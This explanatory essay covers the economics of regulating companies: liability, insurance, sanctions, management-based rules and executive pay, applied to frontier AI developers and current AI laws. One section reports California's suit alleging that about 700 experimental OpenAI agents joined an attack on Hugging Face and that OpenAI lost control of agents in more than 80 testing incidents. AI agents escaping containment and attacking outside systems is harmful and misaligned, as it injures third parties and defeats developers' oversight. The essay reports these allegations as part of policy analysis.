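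Strict liability also affects conduct that nobody measures, because the firm pays for harm however it came about. Suppose the engineers know of a precaution, unknown to inspectors, that costs $500,000 and cuts the chance of an accident by one percentage point. If the firm stands to lose $20m in an accident, the precaution is worth $200,000 to it, and it won't take it. If the firm stands to lose $100m, the precaution is worth $1m, and it will. Liability likewise affects how hard testers look and which dangers they think of. The law doesn't have to list hazards in advance, so the incentive extends to unforeseen ones, provided that courts will award damages for the kind of harm that results. Under a negligence rule, a court would struggle to blame the firm for omitting a precaution that the court didn't know existed.

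Strict liability also affects whether the firm stays in business. Even after testing, it has a 2% chance of an accident, so its expected costs are $6m ($4m for the test and $2m for accidents). A firm that earns $5m before these costs would close. If those earnings equal the product's full value to society, closing is the right outcome, because the product costs more than it is worth.

These results depend on strong assumptions. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists the usual ones: everyone is rational, self-interested, fully informed and uninsured, markets have no other failures, and the courts apply liability in full. Even then, only the firm's incentives are aligned, so it would stop testing if the legislature abolished its liability.

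### When the firm pays only part of the bill

The test pays for itself once the firm's total exposure to an accident reaches $50m, because 8% of $50m is $4m. Full liability would put its exposure at $100m, well above that threshold. But victims often can't prove who harmed them, particularly when the harm develops slowly or has several possible causes. If they can trace the other $80m of losses to the firm only a quarter of the time, its exposure falls to $40m ($20m of its own losses plus a quarter of $80m), and it skips the test.

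Becker's rule suggests that courts could remedy this by multiplying damages by four. The firm would then pay $320m in the quarter of cases where victims trace the harm, and its exposure would return to $100m. American courts can award punitive damages on top of compensation, but they don't generally calculate them this way.

No multiplier helps if the firm can't pay. A firm with $30m of assets can lose at most $30m, so the test is worth no more than $2.4m to it. Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) analyses firms like this, which are called judgment-proof because their assets are too small to cover the damages they might owe. Such a firm takes too little care because it would not bear the full loss.

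Multiplying damages makes more firms judgment-proof. A firm with $100m could pay for the accident in full, but it couldn't pay an award of $320m. After its own loss of $20m, it has $80m left for the victims. They trace the harm to the firm a quarter of the time, so its expected loss from an accident is still its own $20m plus a quarter of the $80m, or $40m. Multiplied damages would make the test worthwhile only if the firm had at least $140m.

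Trout notes, following Randolph Beard (1990), that a firm that spends money on safety has less left to pay victims after an accident, so the victims in effect bear part of the cost. In the example, this saves a judgment-proof firm $80,000 on average (2% of $4m), so the test becomes worth its cost once the firm has $49m in assets, rather than $50m. The less likely an accident is, the smaller the effect, so it adds little incentive to prevent rare disasters.

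Field studies suggest that liability is weaker in practice when companies can't pay for the harm they cause. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins (1990) found that small companies multiplied in industries with long-term hazards, which fits the idea that dangerous work moves to firms with few assets to lose. Judson Boomhower (2019) studied Texas oil and gas producers after the state required a form of insurance that made it harder for them to escape environmental costs through bankruptcy. Environmental outcomes among small producers improved substantially. Their output also fell, and most of the lost production moved to larger producers with better environmental records.

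Nearly every company is judgment-proof for catastrophic harms, meaning that it could not pay the full damages. Suppose a company with $50bn of assets builds an AI system that has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster costing $1tn. The expected harm is $100m, so it would be worth spending up to $100m to remove the risk. But the company can lose only $50bn, a twentieth of the damage, so it will spend no more than $5m. A larger fine or a higher multiplier makes no difference, because the company has nothing more to lose. A severe enough disaster might also stop the courts from functioning, so that no claims could be heard.

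One solution is to charge for the risk in advance. The firm with $30m can't pay $80m after an accident, but it can pay a tax of $8m if it hasn't run the test. Somebody then has to estimate the risk before any accident, from what they can observe about the firm. This loses much of the advantage of strict liability, which was that nobody needed to observe the firm's precautions.

### Insurers as regulators

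The state could leave the estimate to insurance companies. Suppose a law requires the $30m firm to insure against the $80m it might owe other people, and insurers charge exactly what they expect to pay out. An insurer that can tell whether the firm has run the test charges $8m if it hasn't and $1.6m if it has. Testing therefore saves the firm $6.4m in premiums and $1.6m in its own expected losses, a total of $8m, so the firm runs the test even though it could never have paid the damages itself.

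An insurer that can't tell which firms run the test has to charge them all the same premium. The firm then gains only $1.6m from the test and skips it, as it would with no liability. This is moral hazard, taking less care because somebody else bears the risk. Trout therefore asks when insurers reduce losses by more than moral hazard increases them. Insurers can reduce losses by leaving part of each loss with the policyholder, varying premiums with risk, inspecting the firm, and refusing to cover it unless it follows certain practices.

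Insurers have a mixed record of reducing risk. Car insurers jointly funded a research institute that develops safety technology and rates how well vehicles protect people in crashes. Critics of regulation by insurance cite insurers that underpriced risks to win market share, and others that encouraged clients to tick boxes or hide information. Trout expects insurers to help most where accidents are catastrophic and harm third parties. Where the victims are customers, a company already has some reason to be careful, because it could lose sales, and more liability sometimes has little or no effect on product safety.

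Insurers are also least willing to cover catastrophes. Trout finds that existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and estimates that no company can buy more than about $20bn of cover in total. That is 2% of the damage in the trillion-dollar example, and less than the company could pay from its own assets. Insurance would therefore do little to fix the largest developers' inability to pay for a catastrophe. It might still correct other distortions, such as founders' overconfidence, the race for market share, and companies' tendency to underfund safety research that also benefits their rivals.

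The article recommends a law that requires major AI developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a single specialised insurer that they own jointly. A sole insurer would keep the benefits of any safety research it paid for and have no competitors to undercut. The law would also bar "pure captives", insurers owned by the company they insure, because a company insured this way still bears all of its own risk. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the subject but did not fund the research. For disasters too large for any insurer to cover, Trout has proposed that the government charge developers premiums based on their risk, which would amount to a Pigouvian tax. The government would then face the same problem as insurers in judging how dangerous each developer is.

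### Prices and sanctions

In *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), the legal scholar Robert Cooter argued that lawyers are right to distinguish between a tax and a fine of the same expected size, though economists often treat them as equivalent. A price is money that someone must pay to do what the law permits, while a sanction is a penalty for doing what the law forbids.

A firm that can pay a tax instead of testing may do so as often as it likes. If the test is compulsory, the authorities can impose a larger fine the second time a firm skips it, get a court order compelling it to test, and prosecute managers who defy the order. These measures are meant to stop the firm from paying instead of testing, so they are a means of control, even if the first fine is also an incentive.

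People adjust their conduct gradually as a price changes, so a price set too low produces too much of the harm. A sanction makes costs jump at the line between legal and illegal conduct. The firm in the example runs its $4m test whether the fine is $30m or $300m, so officials don't need an accurate estimate of the harm, but they do need to draw the line in the right place. Cooter therefore advised using prices when officials can measure the harm, and sanctions when they can't but know what conduct they want. Advanced AI fits neither case well, because estimates of catastrophic risk vary enormously and experts also disagree about which precautions are adequate.

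There is good evidence that fines change some corporate conduct. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward (2005) studied water pollution by American pulp and paper mills. In the year after a fine, the statewide violation rate fell by about two thirds. Nearly all the effect came through the regulator's reputation, as mills that had not been fined also became more careful. Non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect. Becker's theory predicts that fines work this way, through what firms expect to happen to them.

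Evidence on corporate crime as a whole is weaker. Natalie Schell-Busey, Sally Simpson and colleagues (2016) reviewed studies of deterrence and found more consistent effects when authorities combined several measures than when they relied on one, such as punishment alone. Studies of this kind count recorded violations, so they can't show whether companies became more careful in ways that nobody records. They also can't settle whether a fine weakens people's sense of obligation, as a well-known experiment at day-care centres suggested.

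### When companies respond to each other

The safety-test example has only one firm, but an AI product usually involves at least two. A developer trains a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it for users such as hospitals or law firms. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models such a pair. The developer invests first in performance and safety, the specialist then adds to both, and they share the revenue. In the model, a regulator can set a minimum safety level for either company, with penalties strict enough that neither will sell below it.

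In one simple version, each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, which the developer and the specialist split equally, and each company pays the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.25, so the product has a safety level of 0.5. Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to bring the product to at least 0.4, which is below the existing level. The developer can then spend nothing on safety, because the specialist must reach 0.4 in order to sell the product. The developer's half of the revenue from safety would be 0.2, more than the 0.1875 it kept after costs without the rule, so it stops spending and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

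| Minimum safety level | Safety supplied by the developer | Safety of the finished product | Developer's net gain from safety | Specialist's net gain from safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.4 for the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the last row, which is the other main result, both companies would be better off if both invested more, but neither can trust the other to do so. Well-chosen minimum levels for both solve this problem, and Laufer and colleagues point out that the companies would be willing to pay for such regulation. The rule is a form of control, since it only removes options, but it leaves both companies better off by their own standards.

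Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, reaches a more reassuring conclusion: minimum standards never reduce safety in a model with one developer and several competing firms that use its system. A very strict standard might, however, drive the developer out of the market. The firms bear the costs of accidents, including any fines, and the developer benefits from safety only because it can charge them more for a safer system. Competition leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit, but the developer may invest too little because it captures only part of the benefit. Higher fines for accidents increase total investment in safety but reduce profits, which might slow adoption. Subsidies increase both investment and profits, at the taxpayer's expense.

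The two models give different results for weak standards largely because their downstream firms behave differently. In the simple version of the first model, an unregulated specialist adds 0.25 to whatever it receives, so a developer that cuts back makes the finished product less safe and loses revenue. The minimum level forces the specialist to make up the shortfall, so the developer cuts back. In Tsoy's model, the downstream firms aim for a fixed level of safety and already make up any shortfall, so a standard below that level changes nothing. Which model is more realistic depends on how companies that adapt AI systems decide what to spend on safety, and neither paper has data on that. Tsoy's model also assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks, for which fines are least reliable.

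Some rules can't be enforced perfectly by any set of payoffs. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) considers a regulator that can observe only how an AI system performs on a sample of cases. A provider pays a fee to enter the market and receives a licence that caps its price according to those results. Under an ideal scheme, every compliant provider expects to earn more than the fee and no non-compliant provider does, so the non-compliant ones choose not to enter.

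Singh and colleagues prove that such a scheme exists only if the set of non-compliant results is closed and convex. Convexity means that a random mixture of two failing systems must also fail, and many sensible rules don't have this property. Suppose a rule requires more than 80% accuracy for men and for women separately. One system scores 95% for men and 75% for women, and another scores 75% for men and 95% for women, so both fail. A provider that sends each query to one of the two at random scores 85% for both groups and passes without improving either system.

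The regulator can't fix this by adjusting the licences. The mixture's expected earnings are the average of what the two failing systems would earn, so any licence that makes both unprofitable makes the mixture unprofitable too. Such a licence also excludes an honest provider whose single system scores 85% for both groups, because its results are identical to the mixture's. A limit on one overall average avoids this problem, but a checklist that a product must pass in full usually does not. Safety rules are often checklists, so a regulator that relies on payoffs will have to let in some providers it wants to exclude or lose some it wants to keep.

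### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, over an attack in July on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 of OpenAI's experimental AI agents took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It argues that the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from unsafe experiments, which is close to Pigou's argument. The company's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has since strengthened its safeguards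 (quoted in Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

California is seeking mostly sanctions rather than prices. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) lists civil penalties of $2,500 for each proven violation by each defendant, repayment of improperly obtained money, surrender of any profits from the violations, and orders to stop the practices and end the alleged public nuisance. The $2,500 does not depend on the harm done. OpenAI has acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, although a different way of counting could produce a far larger sum. Taking away the profits is a heavier penalty, but it removes the incentive to break the law only if the company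 expects to be caught every time. A company that expects to be caught a quarter of the time can still expect to keep three quarters of the profits on average.

Detecting incidents is particularly difficult here. The complaint alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 of the incidents, and that it learned of the Hugging Face attack days later, from Hugging Face. If companies pay only for incidents that outsiders discover, they have a reason to disclose less. The suit also claims that OpenAI's public assurances about safety were misleading, which might lead other developers to promise less. Liability can therefore discourage the openness it depends on, unless the law separately requires companies to report what went wrong.

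The harm outsiders have found was also modest compared with what the state fears. Hugging Face reported that the intruders accessed five customer datasets, while the attorney general warns of risks to critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, low damages after a lucky escape are not a problem in principle, as long as the company could pay the enormous damages it would owe after an unlucky one. A court order to contain experimental agents properly doesn't depend on OpenAI's assets or on an estimate of the harm, but a judge must decide what proper containment is, and somebody must check that OpenAI has put it in place.

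## Can regulation shape how a company works, not only what it does?

Like the judge in the OpenAI case, an official who writes a safety rule has to decide which precautions are good enough. Regulators nearly always either name the technology that firms must use or set a result and leave the method to the firms, according to *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* (Carrigan and Harrington, 2015). In the safety-test example, a technology rule would specify the test, and a performance rule would cap the chance of an accident at 2%. The official has to know which test works to write the technology rule, and has to measure the firm's chance of an accident to enforce the performance rule. One firm's accident record is too short to measure that chance.

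Management-based regulation requires less of officials. The firm must analyse its risks and write and follow a plan for managing them, but the law doesn't specify the means or the result. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) sort rules by the stage of a firm's work they govern. Management-based rules govern planning, technology rules govern what the firm does, and performance rules govern the results. They think the case for management-based rules is strongest where firms differ so much, or change so fast, that no single technology suits them all, and where the government can't easily measure results.

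### From hazard analysis to audit

American meat inspection shows how a rule can shape the way a company works. Inspectors traditionally checked carcasses by sight and smell, a method known as "poke and sniff" that is poor at finding bacteria. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture required meat and poultry plants to adopt a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP).

Suppose a plant makes cooked chicken. Its managers draw a flow chart of every stage from delivery to packing and ask what could go wrong at each. They find that salmonella could survive the oven, so the oven becomes a critical control point, a stage at which the plant can remove a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level. The managers then write a plan that states the minimum temperature, how often staff will check it, and what they will do if a batch falls short. Staff have to follow the plan and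 record the readings. When a reading is too low, they must find and remove the cause and keep any contaminated meat off the market. Government inspectors can read the plan and the records and take their own samples. They don't approve the plan in advance, but they can later find it inadequate.

After an accident at Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984, American regulators required plants that handle dangerous chemicals to analyse each process for hazards and write operating procedures. The plants must certify these procedures every year and audit their compliance with the rules every three years.

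Some laws regulate only part of a company's management process. Since 1989, Massachusetts has required heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, and a state-authorised planner must certify each plan. But the law does not oblige firms to carry out their plans, as Coglianese and Nash (2006) point out in *Management-Based Strategies*. The plans are also confidential, so neighbours can't press a firm to act on them.

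### Why planning might align a firm

Requiring a firm to write a plan can change what it does even if it doesn't have to follow the plan. Coglianese and Lazer explain that firms miss some profitable improvements because looking for them costs money. Suppose a study of a plant's chemicals costs $100,000 and has a one-in-four chance of finding a change that would save the firm $300,000 and also reduce pollution. The expected saving is only $75,000, so the firm doesn't commission the study. If the law requires the study, the firm has to spend the $100,000 anyway, and it will make the change if the study finds one. The law affects only what the managers know, not the firm's preferences or how much the change would save.

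This argument applies only to changes that make or save the firm money. If the study identifies a change that would cost the firm $300,000 and save its neighbours $1m, the firm has no financial reason to make it. Coglianese and Lazer accept that regulators may need to require firms to carry out their plans as well as write them.

Defenders of management-based regulation also value it because it uses knowledge the regulator lacks. In the sea-wall example, the government overpaid a low-cost builder by $1m because only the builder knew its own costs. Under a management-based rule, the engineers who know where a plant is weak write its safety procedures, so the regulator doesn't have to learn what they know first. Coglianese and Lazer add that managers are more likely to find rules reasonable, and so to comply with them, if their own organisation wrote them.

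A food safety plan can also create process alignment by building the public aim into people's jobs. Someone has to check the oven thermometer and hold back the batch if the reading is low, whether or not anyone on the shift is thinking about public health. The routine should continue through a gap in enforcement, at least until someone cuts it to save money. A good hazard analysis can also find dangers that no legislator thought of.

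The legal scholar Christine Parker developed the wider theory in *The Open Corporation* (2002). Companies already regulate themselves through codes of conduct, compliance staff, complaints procedures and discipline. Parker argues that the law should regulate this self-regulation, which legal scholars call meta-regulation. The law would hold companies responsible for how well their internal systems work, and open those systems to scrutiny by regulators and people affected by the companies' decisions. A company's own staff would then bring public values into its decisions.

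Neither version requires managers to share the public's aims. *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* (Coglianese and Nash, 2005) describes these strategies as attempts to get firms to use management practices in ways that "align their actions and outcomes with broader social objectives". It adds that the strategies don't necessarily seek to change managers' attitudes, which are much harder for outsiders to observe than actions. The claim is about aligning processes, which is possible even in a company whose managers care only about profit.

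### What happened when states required plans

Some of the best evidence comes from the regulation of toxic chemicals. Fourteen American states adopted planning laws, and *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) used records for just over 31,000 plants to compare those that had to plan with those that didn't. Releases fell further at the plants that had to plan, and these plants were also more likely to reduce pollution at source, for instance by using less of a chemical.

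Coglianese and Nash report that plants under the planning laws cut their toxic chemicals by nearly 60,000 pounds more than comparable plants. That is substantial, given that plants in a similar sample, which Bui (2011) studied in *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, released about 252,000 pounds a year on average. The mechanism is also plausible, since *The Impact of Pollution Prevention* estimates that the average source-reduction project cuts releases of the chemicals it targets by 9–16% in the year a plant carries it out.

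Bui followed 7,157 plants from 1988 to 2003 and found that average releases fell by 11.5–12.4% when a state adopted a pollution-prevention programme. This figure doesn't isolate the effect of a duty to plan, because the programmes ranged from free technical advice to grants, awards, filing fees and penalties for failing to report. Technical advice and education worked best. The effect was much larger in states that adopted programmes early (24%) than in later adopters (5%).

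Both studies rely on plants' own reports, which regulators generally couldn't check. Bui found that penalties for failing to report had little effect on reported releases, except for substances that regulators could easily monitor, where reported releases fell. Filing fees seemed to increase reported releases, but plants may only have changed how they reported.

Reporting thresholds can also exaggerate the decline in pollution, because a plant that gets just below a threshold no longer has to report its remaining pollution. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, a progress report on the research project that produced Bennear's paper, attributes up to 40% of the recorded decline in Massachusetts to this effect. Subtracting the full 40% would still leave most of the state's decline, but the true effect of planning laws may be smaller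 than the reported one.

It is less clear how long the gains last. Some participants at the Harvard conference that Coglianese and Nash summarise expected the largest effects to come late, because new information takes time to reach the people who design products and production lines. But a plant may find its cheapest improvements while writing its first plan and have little left to add by the fifth.

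Some evidence from food safety doesn't depend on companies' own reports. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) cites Minor and Parrett (2017), who found that foodborne illness fell after HACCP rules took effect.

Voluntary codes have done worse. Responsible Care, a code created by the American chemical industry's trade association, requires members to assess the risk of accidents, write emergency plans, train staff and inform local communities. Andrew King and Michael Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation without Sanctions* (2000), compared members with other chemical companies during the code's early years, when the association didn't punish members that ignored it. They found no evidence that the code made members improve faster, and some evidence that members improved more slowly than non-members. The association began to require outside certification in 2003. Coglianese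 and Nash describe similarly disappointing results from a voluntary government programme for metal finishers. More than 300 firms joined and could show improvements, but many of those improvements predated the programme's launch in 1998.

Good management may also be a sign of commitment rather than a cause of good results. The timber company Louisiana-Pacific adopted an environmental management system after the government sued it over illegal air pollution, and then reduced waste at one of its plants. The lawsuit might explain both the system and the improvement. A consultant at the Harvard conference had observed that companies do better with such systems when they want them than when they are forced to have them. If good results depend on commitment, a law that requires only the system will achieve little.

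### The sham test

British sites with environmental management systems kept better records and trained more workers than similar sites without them, but they had just as many accidents and enforcement actions. Coglianese and Nash cite this finding, by Dahlström and colleagues (2003), alongside a larger number of studies that found better results. The British finding would fit symbolic compliance, in which an organisation adopts the visible forms a rule requires without changing the activity the rule was meant to change.

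The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt many of their formal structures because society expects them, not because they help with the work. A school or hospital needs the expected departments and procedures to look legitimate, but it might work badly if it followed them to the letter. Organisations therefore keep the structure separate from the work and avoid looking closely at whether one affects the other, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling.

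Lauren Edelman applied similar reasoning to law in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992). American civil-rights law banned discrimination at work but left it unclear what employers had to do. Many responded by setting up equal-opportunity offices and writing anti-discrimination policies. These showed attention to the law whether or not they changed who got hired. In later work, Edelman found that judges had come to treat such structures as evidence of compliance, often without asking how well they worked, so employers had in effect helped to define what the law required of them.

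The safety-test example shows why a firm might do this. Suppose it can spend $0.5m on a sham test that produces the right documents and passes inspection but leaves the chance of an accident at 10%. The fine for having no test is $30m, inspectors visit one firm in ten, and the firm bears $20m of the damage from an accident.

| | Firm's expected cost with the fine | Firm's expected cost under full liability, without the fine |
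| --- | --- | --- |
| No test | $5m ($2m accident loss + $3m fine) | $10m |
| Sham test | $2.5m ($0.5m test + $2m accident loss) | $10.5m |
| Real test | $4.4m ($4m test + $0.4m accident loss) | $6m |

If the sham didn't exist, the fine would be large enough to make the firm run the real test, but the firm chooses the sham instead. The right-hand column is also the cost to society, since full liability makes the firm pay for all the damage. The law has left society slightly worse off, because the accident is as likely as before and the firm has wasted $0.5m on documents.

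A larger fine doesn't help, because a firm with the right documents never pays it. Even with a $300m fine, the sham would still cost the firm $2.5m. The regulator can instead send inspectors who can recognise a sham. The sham saves $1.9m compared with the real test, so with a $30m fine the inspectors have to recognise about 63% of the shams they examine (10% × 63% × $30m = $1.9m). They must also rarely mistake a real test for a sham, since the risk of an undeserved fine makes the real test less attractive. Alternatively, the regulator can demand records that are hard to fake. Once a convincing sham costs more than $2.4m, the firm prefers the real test.

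Full liability removes the reason to cheat, because sham documents don't reduce what a firm owes after an accident. The firm doesn't need to bear the full $100m for this to work. If every firm must produce at least a sham, the real test becomes cheaper once the firm's exposure passes $43.75m, compared with $50m when it can skip testing openly. The two kinds of law therefore help each other a little. But a firm with only $30m of assets would still choose the sham, which costs it $3.5m on average, against $4.6m for the real test. Where companies couldn't pay for the damage, a process duty depends almost entirely on the quality of inspection.

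A team whose managers count finished tests may come to favour tests that are quick to finish, as the multitask theory predicts, without anyone intending fraud. An inspector, and perhaps the firm's own directors, cannot tell the difference from the results.

### Leashes for AI

Coglianese and Crum argue that management-based regulation suits AI better than fixed rules. They compare it to a leash, which lets a dog explore but protects others only while somebody holds the other end. They prefer this image to the "guardrails" politicians often call for, because guardrails on a road follow a known route, and they think AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for that. A single language model can write code, summarise research and give medical information, and retraining may change how well it does each.

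Their example of a fixed rule that fails is a ban on using race as a variable. A model can still learn to discriminate through postcodes that correlate with race, and a developer barred from using data on race will find that discrimination harder to notice. A management-based rule would instead require the developer to document what the system is for, identify how it might fail or do harm, test for those failures, correct them and repeat the process. It could also require red-teaming, outside audits and access to the records for regulators. Requirements would be stricter for systems that could do more harm or had already caused problems, and for some of these a regulator might have to approve the company's plan.

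In a fatal accident in Arizona in 2018, a self-driving car detected a woman crossing a dark road 5.6 seconds before hitting her, but never classified her consistently. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's safety plan might have asked for more testing at night. That is possible, but the case also shows how a procedure can fail. The company had put a human in the car to watch the system and take over if it failed, but she was allegedly watching television on her phone, so she was supervising it only in a formal sense.

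Coglianese and Crum don't rule out fixed rules where the right response is clear. For example, the law could require a chatbot to give crisis line details to a user who asks how to harm themselves. The US National Academies (2018) say that most safety regulators combine the two approaches, and advise regulators to consider how well they can audit and inspect before relying on management systems.

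Coglianese and Lazer recommend management-based rules where firms vary and the government can't easily measure results. But a regulator that can't measure how safe a product is will also struggle to tell a real risk analysis from a sham, which is the main weakness in the case for leashes. Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge that firms probably won't carry out costly plans in ways that serve the social aim unless the regulator can make them take it seriously. Meat inspectors can at least test for bacteria, but there is no equally reliable test for whether an AI system will one day help somebody make a weapon.

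### What AI laws require

Most AI laws now in force or about to take effect rely heavily on process duties.

| Law | Rules on conduct | Rules on process | Who checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Bans some uses and sets standards for training data | Risk and quality management for high-risk systems | Mostly the provider itself, under official supervision |
| California's SB 53 | Few, mainly a deadline for reporting incidents | A published safety framework, which the developer must follow | State officials |
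| New York's RAISE Act | Few, mainly a deadline for reporting incidents | A published safety framework | State officials |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Few | Similar to California's | Independent auditors every year from 2028 |

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates both what companies do and how they work. Article 5 bans certain uses, such as some forms of social scoring, and Article 10 sets standards for the data used to train high-risk systems. Coglianese and Crum read Article 9, on risk management, as a leash. It requires a "continuous iterative process" throughout a system's life. The provider must identify and evaluate foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, take measures against them, and watch for new ones after the system goes on sale. Article 17 also requires a quality-management system with written procedures for design, testing and record-keeping, and a clear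 division of responsibility among staff.

The Act originally set August 2026 as the date for most of these high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Since August 2025, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had separate duties to assess and reduce serious risks, and the Act lets the Commission fine them from August 2026. All these duties are too new for anyone to know whether they have made AI systems safer.

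SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Each developer decides how much risk is acceptable, so a company with a lax framework can comply fully. Companies also have a reason to keep their promises vague, because departing from their own framework breaks the law. Massachusetts avoids this problem by not requiring firms to follow their plans, but firms can then write ambitious plans and ignore them.

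New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with annual revenue above $500m to publish safety frameworks and to report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). The fine for a first violation is at most $1m. If the state caught half of all violations, the maximum fine would deter only those that saved the company less than $500,000, although bad publicity might cost it much more. None of these state laws changes a company's purpose, as a safety duty in its charter might.

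The Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Audits could expose sham tests, but much depends on who chooses and pays the auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). The auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution.

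*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. Awareness of the possible harms has grown, work on preventing them has become more professional and routine, and more companies use toolkits, guidelines and documentation. But staff often lack the training and organisational support to do this work well, and the tools often don't fit the products they are building. Deng and colleagues want regulators to put "substantive accountability over procedural compliance". They also think companies build capacity for this work when they expect regulation, so a law may have some effect before it comes into force.

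This pattern could reflect symbolic compliance, or companies that are sincerely trying but haven't yet learned how. The evidence can't easily separate the two because it mainly records what staff told researchers. Most of the studies relied on interviews, and only two ran controlled experiments. The review also stops at August 2025, before SB 53 applied, so it describes practices that companies adopted largely without a legal duty.

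Incident reports might eventually provide better evidence, if companies file them. But SB 53 requires reports only of critical incidents, so it may not cover many of the incidents that OpenAI allegedly failed to disclose.

Members of Congress have proposed going further. The news outlet Transformer compares three proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), none of which was law in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Blocking a model controls what a company does, however well the company manages its risks. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards beyond this. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would forbid companies to release an advanced model without approval, so a company would have to convince the government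 before release instead of answering for its work afterwards.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would use both of the methods that work against sham tests in the example. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see how staff run tests as well as read the results. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would give them a reason to want real tests. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months. Liability would still be a weak incentive to prevent a catastrophe that cost more than the developer could pay, so for those risks the draft would rely on the evaluators being able to recognise a sham test.

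## Can law change what a company is for?

A company that wanted its safety tests to work would not fake them, so evaluators would have no fake tests to catch. Fines, liability and planning duties do not change a company's aims. Other rules try to change those aims, or the rewards and powers of the people who carry them out.

| Rule | What it changes | What kind of alignment it could produce |
| --- | --- | --- |
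| Pay in shares, deferred bonuses | What executives gain | Incentive alignment |
| Directors' duties, benefit corporation status | What directors may consider and what shareholders can sue them for | None by itself, but it protects directors who already hold the public aim |
| Control by a nonprofit or trust | Who decides | Value alignment, if the new controllers share the public aim |
| Profit caps | What owners gain | Incentive alignment, by weakening a competing incentive |

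### Paying executives like owners

Executive pay is the oldest of these tools, and companies first used it to reduce the agency costs that Jensen and Meckling described. In *Performance Pay and Top-Management Incentives* (1990), Jensen and Kevin Murphy estimated how much chief executives' wealth changed with shareholders' wealth in large American companies between 1974 and 1986. For every $1,000 shareholders gained or lost, the chief executive gained or lost $3.25. Of this, $2.50 came from shares the executive owned, 30 cents from salary and bonuses, 15 cents from stock options and 30 cents from the risk of dismissal. A chief executive who wasted $10m of shareholders' money could expect to lose only $32,500.

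The number alone doesn't prove Jensen and Murphy's view that this link was far too weak. Joseph Haubrich (1994) calculated that a link this weak could be the best one for a sufficiently risk-averse executive, who would demand a lot of extra pay to accept a stronger one. Brian Hall and Jeffrey Liebman (1998) added that a tiny share of a huge company is still a lot of money, so an ordinary good or bad year could change a chief executive's wealth by millions.

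Companies strengthened the link mainly with stock options, which give an executive the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. Tax law encouraged this. In 1993 Congress tried to restrain executive pay by limiting the tax deduction for each top executive's pay to $1m a year, but it exempted performance-based pay, and most options qualified. By 2000 options made up about half of chief executives' pay at the largest American companies, and their total pay had risen steeply.

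A stock option rewards an executive for a rise in the share price without punishing a fall. Suppose a company's shares trade at $100 and its chief executive holds options to buy at that price. A safe project would raise the shares to $105. A risky one is equally likely to take them to $130 or $60, an average of $95, so the shareholders prefer the safe project. Each option pays $5 under the safe project and an average of $15 under the risky one, so the executive prefers the risky one.

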